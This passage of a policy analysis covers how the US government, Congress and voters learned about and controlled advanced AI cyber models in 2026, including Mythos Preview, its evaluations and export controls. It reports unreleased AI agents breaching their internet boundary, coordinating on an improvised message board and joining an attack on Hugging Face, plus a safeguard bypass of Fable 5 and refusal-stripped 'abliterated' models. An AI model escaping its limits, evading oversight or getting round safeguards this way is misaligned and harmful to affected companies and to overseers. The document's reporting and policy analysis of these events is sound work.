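Several critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Security researcher Bruce Schneier called the alarm mostly "marketing hype" in The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* and argued that many smaller models were just as capable. AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama", according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. *Against Credulous AI Hype* suggests that Anthropic had a financial motive because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that it could have been building excitement for a model that was not ready.

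The same essay quotes podcast host Rob Wiblin, who took the opposite view and thought Anthropic was giving up enormous revenue by holding the model back. When critics accused him of alarmism over the model, Wiblin replied in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the chance that people had overstated its abilities was about even.

A warning can be both accurate and good publicity, so motives can't settle whether this one was accurate. Tests of the model are more useful, including one on curl. The Linux Foundation had offered Stenberg access to the model under Glasswing. Stenberg signed a contract and waited for weeks, but never got access. Someone who did have access used the model to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, rejected three as false positives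 and classed the fifth as an ordinary bug.

Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, more than Mythos did. But those fixes had also removed the easier bugs, and curl is one of the most heavily tested programs. Stenberg acknowledged that the model might do much better elsewhere.

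Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), explains much of the disagreement by separating discovery (finding a weakness in a program) from exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack). Curl's experience tested discovery, whereas most of the benchmarks measured exploit development.

To compare models on exploits, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into a single index and measured each model against the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that some critics considered equal to Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead. Many early comparisons could not show a difference between the two models because both scored close to the maximum on the tests used.

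Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two of the newer tests behind this result. This calls for some caution, although academics built both tests and AISI's separate tests support the same conclusion.

The evidence on discovery is weaker. Epoch counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found that the number exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase looks like an effect of the new model, but it could also reflect more searching, since Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits and organisations that search harder find more with any tool. The startup AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that someone has already located is easier than finding it in a large program, so this result only partly supports Schneier's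 argument.

Partners' reports fit Epoch's conclusion that older models were already good at discovery. Mozilla compared Mythos Preview with elite security researchers but found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that it could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. Both save time for people who have little of it, and even Stenberg praised the report's low rate of false positives among ordinary bugs.

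Sceptics had a reasonable case that Anthropic overstated how new the model's bug-finding was. Any claim that the whole warning was hype was wrong, because the model had become much better at developing exploits, the skill that most directly helps an attacker.

### Checking a model that outsiders cannot use

AISI had early access and no product to sell, so its tests are the strongest independent evidence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to fully control, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

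AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the model started with access to it. The result showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks, but did not show how it would perform against well-defended ones.

AISI's first results were soon out of date because they came from an early version of the model. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and also solved a second simulation, which the early version had failed every time. According to Epoch, Glasswing partners had been given this stronger version on April 7. People who took AISI's first results as a description of the partners' model were therefore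 underestimating it. Outsiders could not learn of the difference until Anthropic supplied the newer version and AISI published its results.

Most researchers had no access. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who didn't doubt some of the results but wanted to know the test conditions and how much people had helped.

For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic kept the details private and published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the document describing the flaw. Changing the document changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the text. When Anthropic later releases the document, readers can compute the hash again and confirm that the company wrote it before the announcement. Until then, they can't tell whether the flaw is serious or even real.

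Public knowledge therefore lags behind the capability. Anthropic called disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" for that reason. A legislator deciding what to do in April had to rely on AISI's tests and on accounts from the company and partners it had selected.

### The dispute over confidentiality terms

Partners also knew things that similar organisations did not. Suppose a large hospital uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in software that smaller hospitals also use. It can protect itself, but the others stay exposed unless someone warns them. Gottheimer used a similar example in a second letter to Anthropic, reproduced in *RELEASE* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). He had learned that a non-disclosure agreement stopped partners from sharing critical vulnerabilities with other organisations, and he urged Anthropic to cancel that restriction. He also asked OpenAI to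 allow such sharing in its own restricted programme.

Anthropic disputed the description. A spokesperson said there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA", but confirmed that the agreements contained confidentiality protections, which the partners had requested. According to Techzine, partners worried that sharing sensitive findings would make them targets. That fear is reasonable for a company with unpatched flaws, but confidentiality does not help other users of the same software.

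Anthropic changed the terms anyway, allowing partners to share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure practices. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that the change came the same day Gottheimer released the letter. His office announced the change on May 18, almost six weeks after the programme launched.

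Even under the old terms, Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla had publicly credited Mythos with finding large numbers of vulnerabilities (Quartz, 2026). Gottheimer cited no case in his letter in which the terms stopped a partner from warning someone, though such a case would be hard for an outsider to discover. Still, a member of Congress learned of a restriction, objected to it publicly and got it changed promptly without a new law. He could do so because Anthropic had announced the programme. If the company had shared the model with the same partners in secret, legislators would have been much less likely to hear about the terms.

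Allowing partners to talk also does not give anyone else access to the model. On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, for a total of roughly 200. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. In October it moved the existing partners into a wider programme that has three levels of access and accepts applications from security teams.

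## What Congress, the White House and voters learned about AI capabilities in 2026

Gottheimer wrote publicly to Anthropic, but other members of Congress learned about Mythos Preview mainly from the news and closed briefings. The earliest closed briefing with a known date was on April 23. That was 16 days after the announcement and at least six weeks after Anthropic first warned executive branch officials.

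### Closed briefings on models the public could not use

On April 23 OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, which oversees CISA. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) described this as one of the first times lawmakers had heard from the companies about the cyber threats posed by their new models. A committee aide said the briefings covered recent frontier models, what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure, and a White House memo accusing China of copying American models through distillation (training one model on another's answers).

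The aide did not tell Axios what the models had done. Staff may share classified information only with people authorised to receive it, which rules out reporters and constituents. A member who learned something alarming from classified information could not repeat it in an open hearing. Staff could still discuss anything the companies had published, such as Anthropic's system card, so in public they had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts.

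OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees and the White House that week. Anthropic said it regularly briefed congressional staff on its models' capabilities. Some staff may therefore have heard about Mythos Preview before April 23.

Anthropic met the committee itself, again in private, on May 13. Logan Graham and Josh Tilstra, who works on the company's national security policy, led the session, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. They demonstrated live how the model identifies software flaws and reasons about them. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, missed the session, as did Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs its cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat. Ramirez's staff were to brief her afterwards.

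Members asked whether federal agencies were using the model, where CISA stood, and whether Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was getting in the way. They also discussed water systems and other services with little money for security, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). These were good questions, because CISA reportedly still lacked full access to the model. But much of the conversation was about keeping America's lead over China in computing power. Axios reported that another closed meeting between Anthropic and the committee was largely about distillation and export controls.

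Committee spokesperson Anna Holland said closed doors allowed "more substantive discussions" with technology executives. She may well be right, since a company can describe an unpatched flaw in private but not in public. But voters can't judge how well their representatives responded to what they heard. Committee Democrats also wanted a classified briefing from Anthropic after the May meeting, which suggests that the session left out some of what they wanted to know.

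Senators Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard about Mythos Preview from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, whose agency was already using the model. Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on May 7 and 8, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). By then the model had been public knowledge for a month.

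Ogles chaired the public hearing on June 4. None of the four witnesses Hendrix lists worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, so the people who knew most about the withheld models did not testify. In its summary, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) emphasised that America needs to stay ahead of cyber threats and that state and local governments need better basic security.

### The April demonstration of models without safeguards

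The day before the classified briefings, House members had seen a different kind of AI risk, from existing models stripped of their safeguards. Researchers from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a University of Nebraska centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security, brought laptops running these models to a closed session that any House member could attend. Some of the models were "abliterated", meaning that someone had disabled the part that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

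The researchers hid the models' names and let members type their own questions. Committee chairman Andrew Garbarino asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, according to a Politico article that the House Homeland Security Committee reproduced in *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). NCITE had also asked two models to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The model with safeguards refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions.

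Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary" and said that "guardrails need to be attached". Ogles said that "AI is advancing so rapidly and Congress is light years behind", and was struck by how easily anyone could get the tools. NCITE (2026) made the same point in its account of the day.

The committee invited the researchers back on September 1 to repeat the exercise for all of Congress. By then there were more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023, according to NCITE (2026). Anyone can download them for free and run them on their own computer, where neither the police nor the original developer can see what users ask. Representative Don Bacon, whose Nebraska district includes the university, had not known such models existed.

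Bacon's case shows that legislators may not hear about a capability even when it is public. Companies had not hidden these models, and thousands were available to anyone who looked, but he learned about them only when researchers from his district showed him one.

### Does seeing a model work move legislators more?

Pedro Allende, the Department of Homeland Security's under secretary for science and technology, said at the September event that "seeing is believing" and that no briefing paper could replace typing a question and reading the answer. His department funds NCITE's work, so he is not neutral, but the reactions in April seem to support him. Members talked about fear and guardrails after the NCITE session, while an aide listed the topics covered after the classified briefings.

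The difference may have other causes. The companies briefed staff, who seldom speak on the record, and the material was classified. Members who saw the demonstration could talk to reporters as soon as they came out. Even if both sessions had been equally alarming, we would have heard much more about the demonstration.

The subjects were different too. Members of Congress can understand a plan to kidnap one of them more easily than a flaw in server software, which has to be explained. Some of the audience also already shared the researchers' concerns. Pfluger was working on the issue before the demonstration, though it may have made him more determined. He had asked the Government Accountability Office in March to study how extremists could use AI, and the committee had passed his bill on AI and terrorism the previous autumn, as the newsletter Control Plane noted.

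The May 13 meeting is a closer comparison, because Anthropic demonstrated Mythos Preview live and promoted its defensive uses. The aide who described that meeting concluded that federal agencies, including civilian ones, needed access to the best American models so that they could find and fix flaws first. Pfluger, by contrast, had wanted limits after the NCITE session, where terrorism researchers gave the demonstration. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the presenter and the framing affect what legislators conclude, even when they have all seen a model work.

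A short demonstration can also give a false impression. Someone who reads a fluent plan for an attack can't tell in a few minutes whether it would work, or whether an ordinary web search would have turned up the same material. Answering those questions takes tests like AISI's, which produce much less vivid results. Hands-on use is a good way for legislators to learn that a capability exists, but it doesn't let them measure it well.

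The events of 2026 cannot substitute for a proper experiment, in which one randomly chosen group of legislators or staff would see the demonstration, another would get the same facts on paper, and researchers would compare the questions and bills each group produced over the following months.

### The Hugging Face incident as a political event

The July attack on Hugging Face was what political scientists call a "focusing event," a sudden, visible event that pushed the problem of unreleased models up the political agenda. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that one of its unreleased models had taken part in the attack, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked outside companies in three incidents during testing.

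Until then, legislators had mostly heard about the good or harm people could do with an unreleased model. This time, a company outside the test had suffered a real break-in, without any misuse by a customer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that the public needed to know how AI companies use their own models internally, as well as how they test products before release.

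The response in Congress was quick and at first bipartisan. On August 3 Ogles and Ramirez jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). Common Dreams reported that a week later a group of Democrats called on Congress to regulate AI, warning that the incidents could be "the canary in the coal mine". Some of President Trump's allies were also unhappy with the administration's voluntary approach. PYMNTS reported that Steve Bannon thought the national security risks justified at least basic rules.

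### Casar's requests and the companies' answers

On August 10, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic. Twenty-eight members joined Casar on the letter to OpenAI, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), and 21 joined the letter to Anthropic. They asked for the incident logs and answers to more than 20 detailed questions. The questions to OpenAI included how often its models had reached the internet without permission, whether anyone had warned the company, and when it could have stopped the attack.

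Anthropic replied on August 24 and OpenAI on August 31. OpenAI pointed to its published report, a conference presentation and outside investigations, including one by METR and Redwood Research. It was also building systems to shut down misbehaving models automatically. Meanwhile, staff responded to each alert and paused the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Neither company released its logs.

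On September 2, Casar told both companies that their answers were "insufficient" and asked for full ones by September 15. He had good reason to want more from OpenAI. Casar (2026) summarised reports showing that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's systems, and that some 700 took part in the attack. The agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26. Security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued each time.

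OpenAI gave outside investigators six days of supervised access to the evidence. They did not see all of the models' output, and they could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first breach in May. Casar still had no answer on how often internally deployed models had exceeded their limits in the past year, or on whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the incident.

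In the second letter, Casar (2026) asked Anthropic which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour, and Casar replied that nobody outside the company could check this without the logs. Anthropic had agreed to an independent review by METR, which might settle the point without full publication. Logs can contain security details that would help attackers, which is a reason to show them to Congress in private but does not justify withholding them altogether.

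The timing of Anthropic's review shows that disclosure by one company can lead to discoveries at another. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and went through 141,006 test runs. Without that disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to learn what its models had done.

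Casar got less than Gottheimer had in May, partly because his request was more demanding. Gottheimer had asked Anthropic to relax a confidentiality rule, while Casar wanted raw evidence about failures that might expose both companies to lawsuits. As a member of the minority party, he could not force them to hand it over. A committee with subpoena power could have forced them to if its majority had wanted to.

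### President Trump's statements

Ten days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, an official said that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles planned to meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei about the model (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). In May, Trump postponed an order on AI hours before he was due to sign it because he didn't want to endanger America's lead in AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by AM 590 The Answer. He issued an order on AI security on June 2 and a memorandum four days later. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the two directives as a turn toward more caution.

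When asked about the Hugging Face incident on July 29, Trump said, "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls*). He added that restrictions must not put the United States behind China. On September 13, he warned against slowing AI down but still did not oppose some guardrails (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*).

Trump's tone changed sharply the next day, when he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" in a series of social media posts, according to The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two days earlier, Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had then made similar appeals, according to RTL Today's *Truth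 Social posts* (2026).

Trump still knew what AI models could do when he wrote the posts. His officials had known about Mythos Preview since March, and he had discussed controls in July. In *I am the Hoax Buster*, Basu (2026) explains the posts mainly by politics, arguing that Trump saw the AI boom as his own achievement and the warnings as an attack on it. David Sacks, an influential adviser, had been telling a podcast audience that the panic was manufactured. The posts also targeted predictions of a robot takeover, which a person can reject while still believing that AI makes hacking easier.

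By the end of September, executives had visited the White House and signed a voluntary accord. On October 4, Trump created a task force named the "Super Intelligence Force", after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Newsday's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks.

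The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which makes him well placed to find out about unreleased models. Trump also told the group to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators. A task force can improve officials' understanding of AI, but it doesn't itself impose new rules on AI companies.

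In November Trump again said the risks were manageable and was open to guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On November 19 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on whether he then opposed "globalist regulation", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), or "robust regulation", as reported in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which uses White House press pool reports.

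That one word matters because a president who opposes globalist regulation could still sign a strict American law, while one who opposes robust regulation probably wouldn't. Both versions are consistent with Trump's most stable position from July to November, that AI needs some care but nothing should slow America down against China. The September posts departed only from the view that AI needs some care.

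### Why polls can't easily measure the effect of one announcement

Anthropic's announcement was only one of many events from which voters learned about AI capabilities. In early September Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, wrote in a post that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 70 million views within about a day, according to a broadcast carried by OPB. That figure counts views rather than people, and many of the views may have come from outside the United States, but few technical reports reach an audience anywhere near that size.

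| Date in 2026 | Event | What a voter might have concluded |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Press reports the leak of Anthropic's draft | A company has an unusually capable hacking model |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Some models may be too dangerous to release |
| April 21–22 | Florida opens a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a campus shooting; House members describe models without safeguards | Chatbots can help people plan violence |
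| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face attack | Models can cause harm during testing |
| Early September | Coxon resigns | Some of AI's own developers fear extinction |
| September 12–14 | Amodei calls for a slowdown; Trump calls takeover fears a hoax | AI risk is a party-political question |

If a poll found more concern about AI in October than in March, any of the events in the table could have caused the increase, and so could people's own experience with new models. Local anger over data centres, which became a major issue in the midterm elections, could also have raised concern even if people had learned nothing about capabilities.

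To isolate the effect of the announcement, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before March 26 and again between April 7 and April 21. A question about concern would not measure awareness of Mythos Preview, because someone may be worried about jobs or electricity bills without having heard of the model. It would be better to ask people what they had heard about the model and what they thought it could do.

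If Trump's supporters became less worried after reading the September posts and his opponents became more worried, the national average might barely move even though opinion had changed a great deal. Pollsters would have to report the parties separately to detect that. An experiment that showed a description of Mythos Preview to only some respondents would measure the effect of that information more clearly, although reading a paragraph in a survey is not much like following a news story for weeks.

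### What silence or an immediate release would have changed

The announcement can be compared with two alternatives: Anthropic could have said nothing, or it could have released the model without warning.

By April, Anthropic could hardly have stayed completely silent, because the draft had leaked and the company had confirmed that the model existed. If it had disclosed nothing more, legislators would have had a rumour and a few quotations, without the system card, the partner programme or AISI's public tests. Executive branch officials would still have known about the model, and the NSA might still have had it. Silence would therefore have widened the gap between what the executive branch and Congress knew.

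Without Anthropic's Mythos Preview announcement in the spring, Congress would probably still have learned about unreleased models from OpenAI's part in the July break-in, which Hugging Face discovered itself. The announcement came 15 weeks before July 21, so Congress learned about the problem at most about 15 weeks sooner because of it. In those weeks Congress held the May meeting and the June hearing, and the administration issued its order on AI security. The Associated Press linked the push for government vetting to growing concern about AI's hacking abilities, especially among banks. Private warnings could have produced some of that concern, since Bessent and Powell called in the bank executives on the day of the announcement.

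Researchers would have learned more from an immediate public release than they did from the announcement. Sceptics could have tested the model themselves, and the argument over whether the warning was marketing might have ended in days. It is less certain that legislators would have learned more, because abliterated models had been free to download for years when Bacon first heard of them. A release would also have given attackers Mythos Preview while maintainers still had thousands of reported flaws to check and fix.

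Announcing the model while withholding it therefore looks like the better choice politically, because it gave legislators something specific to ask about without giving attackers access to the model. This holds only if the capabilities the company announces are real and outsiders such as AISI can check them. People would soon stop listening to a company that regularly announced dangerous models nobody could test.

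### Knowing, understanding and acting

| Group | Knowing | Understanding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Strong: officials heard before the public | Mixed: concern about hacking alongside the "hoax" posts | Moderate: an order, a voluntary accord and a task force |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Strong from late April | Fair: good questions about agencies' access, much attention to China | Limited: briefings, a hearing and requests for information |
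| Other members of Congress | Uneven: some knew little as late as September | Strong among the members who questioned the companies, unknown for most | Limited: letters and bills, but no federal framework by September |
| Voters | Broad by September, mostly through alarming news | Hard to judge without well-timed polls | Hard to attribute: data centres were also an election issue |

As 2026 went on, lack of information explained less of Congress's inaction. By September 10, OpenAI itself was asking for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Members who still opposed such rules could not reasonably say they hadn't been warned, though they could argue that the rules were premature, were badly designed or would help China.

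Legislators had seen demonstrations and read about spectacular failures, but Casar could not find out how often models used inside the companies had exceeded their limits. Without that number, Congress can't tell whether the July incidents were rare accidents or just the few that someone noticed.

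## June to September 2026: the US government controls who may use or test new models

While members of Congress were asking AI companies for information, executive branch officials were already deciding who could use the newest models. They began in April with an informal objection. By mid-June they had invoked export-control law against two Anthropic models, three days after the company released them.

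### The White House objects to more Mythos users

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, for a total of roughly 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report.

Officials had some reason to worry about security. Every extra organisation gives attackers another way to reach the model, and that week Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to it. But the 70 organisations also had systems to protect, and they couldn't use the model to search for flaws while they waited.

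Officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing down the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks and others believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, and that its new supplier deals would take time to help. Because the NSA was among the users, this was partly a security argument. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Outsiders could not tell who was right without knowing how much capacity Anthropic had and how much of it the government wanted.

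The objection had an effect for about five weeks, until Anthropic's June expansion of the programme went well beyond the number officials had resisted.

Officials had more influence over a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos, which Anthropic had granted. They considered imposing export controls but held off after Anthropic revoked the access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

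### The June 2 executive order

CAISI had already reached agreements in May with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before deployment, and had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements.

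On June 2 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a revised version of the order he had postponed in May. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer would first ask the government whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would consult other officials and decide, using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking abilities. If the model was covered, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners.

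Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before even the first outside partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. Many accounts instead describe the period as a review before public release. An earlier version of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

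A month of exclusive access to a model would let agencies look for flaws in their own systems before anyone else could exploit them. Keeping the benchmark classified also makes sense, because a developer who knew the test could train a model to score just under the threshold. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

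Trump ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order was "voluntary in form" but set up a significant system for reviewing models. A company that depends on federal contracts or fears export controls may not feel free to decline a review.

The order also does little to inform anyone outside the executive branch and the companies. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but the order does not require them to tell Congress which models they have reviewed or what they found. It also leaves a gap for internal deployment, because the 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, and a company that intends to keep a model for its own staff has no such date.

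### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: from release to shutdown in three days

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against uses such as hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

US officials, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

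Then researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon alerted the government.

At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

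Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details, and said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible bypass. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick identified the users he was worried about but did not describe the technical finding.

He had a serious case for acting quickly. Fable 5's safeguards separated it from a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for the public. If they failed, a foreign intelligence service could use the model for weeks while American experts debated how bad the failure was. Commerce could later reverse a ban, but not the damage from an attack. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the administration was right to treat such abilities as a national security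 issue but warned against disadvantaging American companies and defenders, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*.

The case was weaker if the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small, cheap model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

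Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but independent experts reached it too. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. If they were right, the order deprived American defenders of a useful tool without keeping anything from China.

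Officials could reply that one bypass suggests there are others, and Anthropic itself had written that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But the same is true of every company's safeguards, and Anthropic argued that a standard this strict would stop all new releases.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence it would not otherwise need. An expert quoted by Dawn said Commerce had never used this power over emerging technologies. Other specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers use an AI model remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as extending laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model.

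### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that this work had "yielded significant progress" and approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, numbering more than 100 according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

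OpenAI was negotiating with the administration over GPT-5.6 Sol in the same weeks, so the two companies' customers gained and lost access in parallel.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | A small number of partners | Not released |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers | Not released |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 US organisations | About 20 customers |
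| July 1 | Public | Selected US organisations | About 20 customers |
| July 9 | Public | Selected US organisations | Public |

For four days at the end of June, organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the safer version stayed switched off. This followed from the government's stated worry about who might use the models, because officials could vet 100 American organisations but not the public.

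At the end of the dispute, Anthropic also promised designated agencies expanded early access to future models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that protect them. It offered staff and computing power for the tests and said it would quickly report serious jailbreaks. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation, but Anthropic made the commitments in the same announcement as Fable 5's return. The order covering such access described it as voluntary.

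### GPT-5.6 Sol and its 20 approved customers

Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's abilities. At their request, it began with a limited preview on June 26. O'Brien reported that only roughly 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use the model, and that OpenAI had not named them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording leaves unclear whether officials had to approve the partners or were only told who they were.

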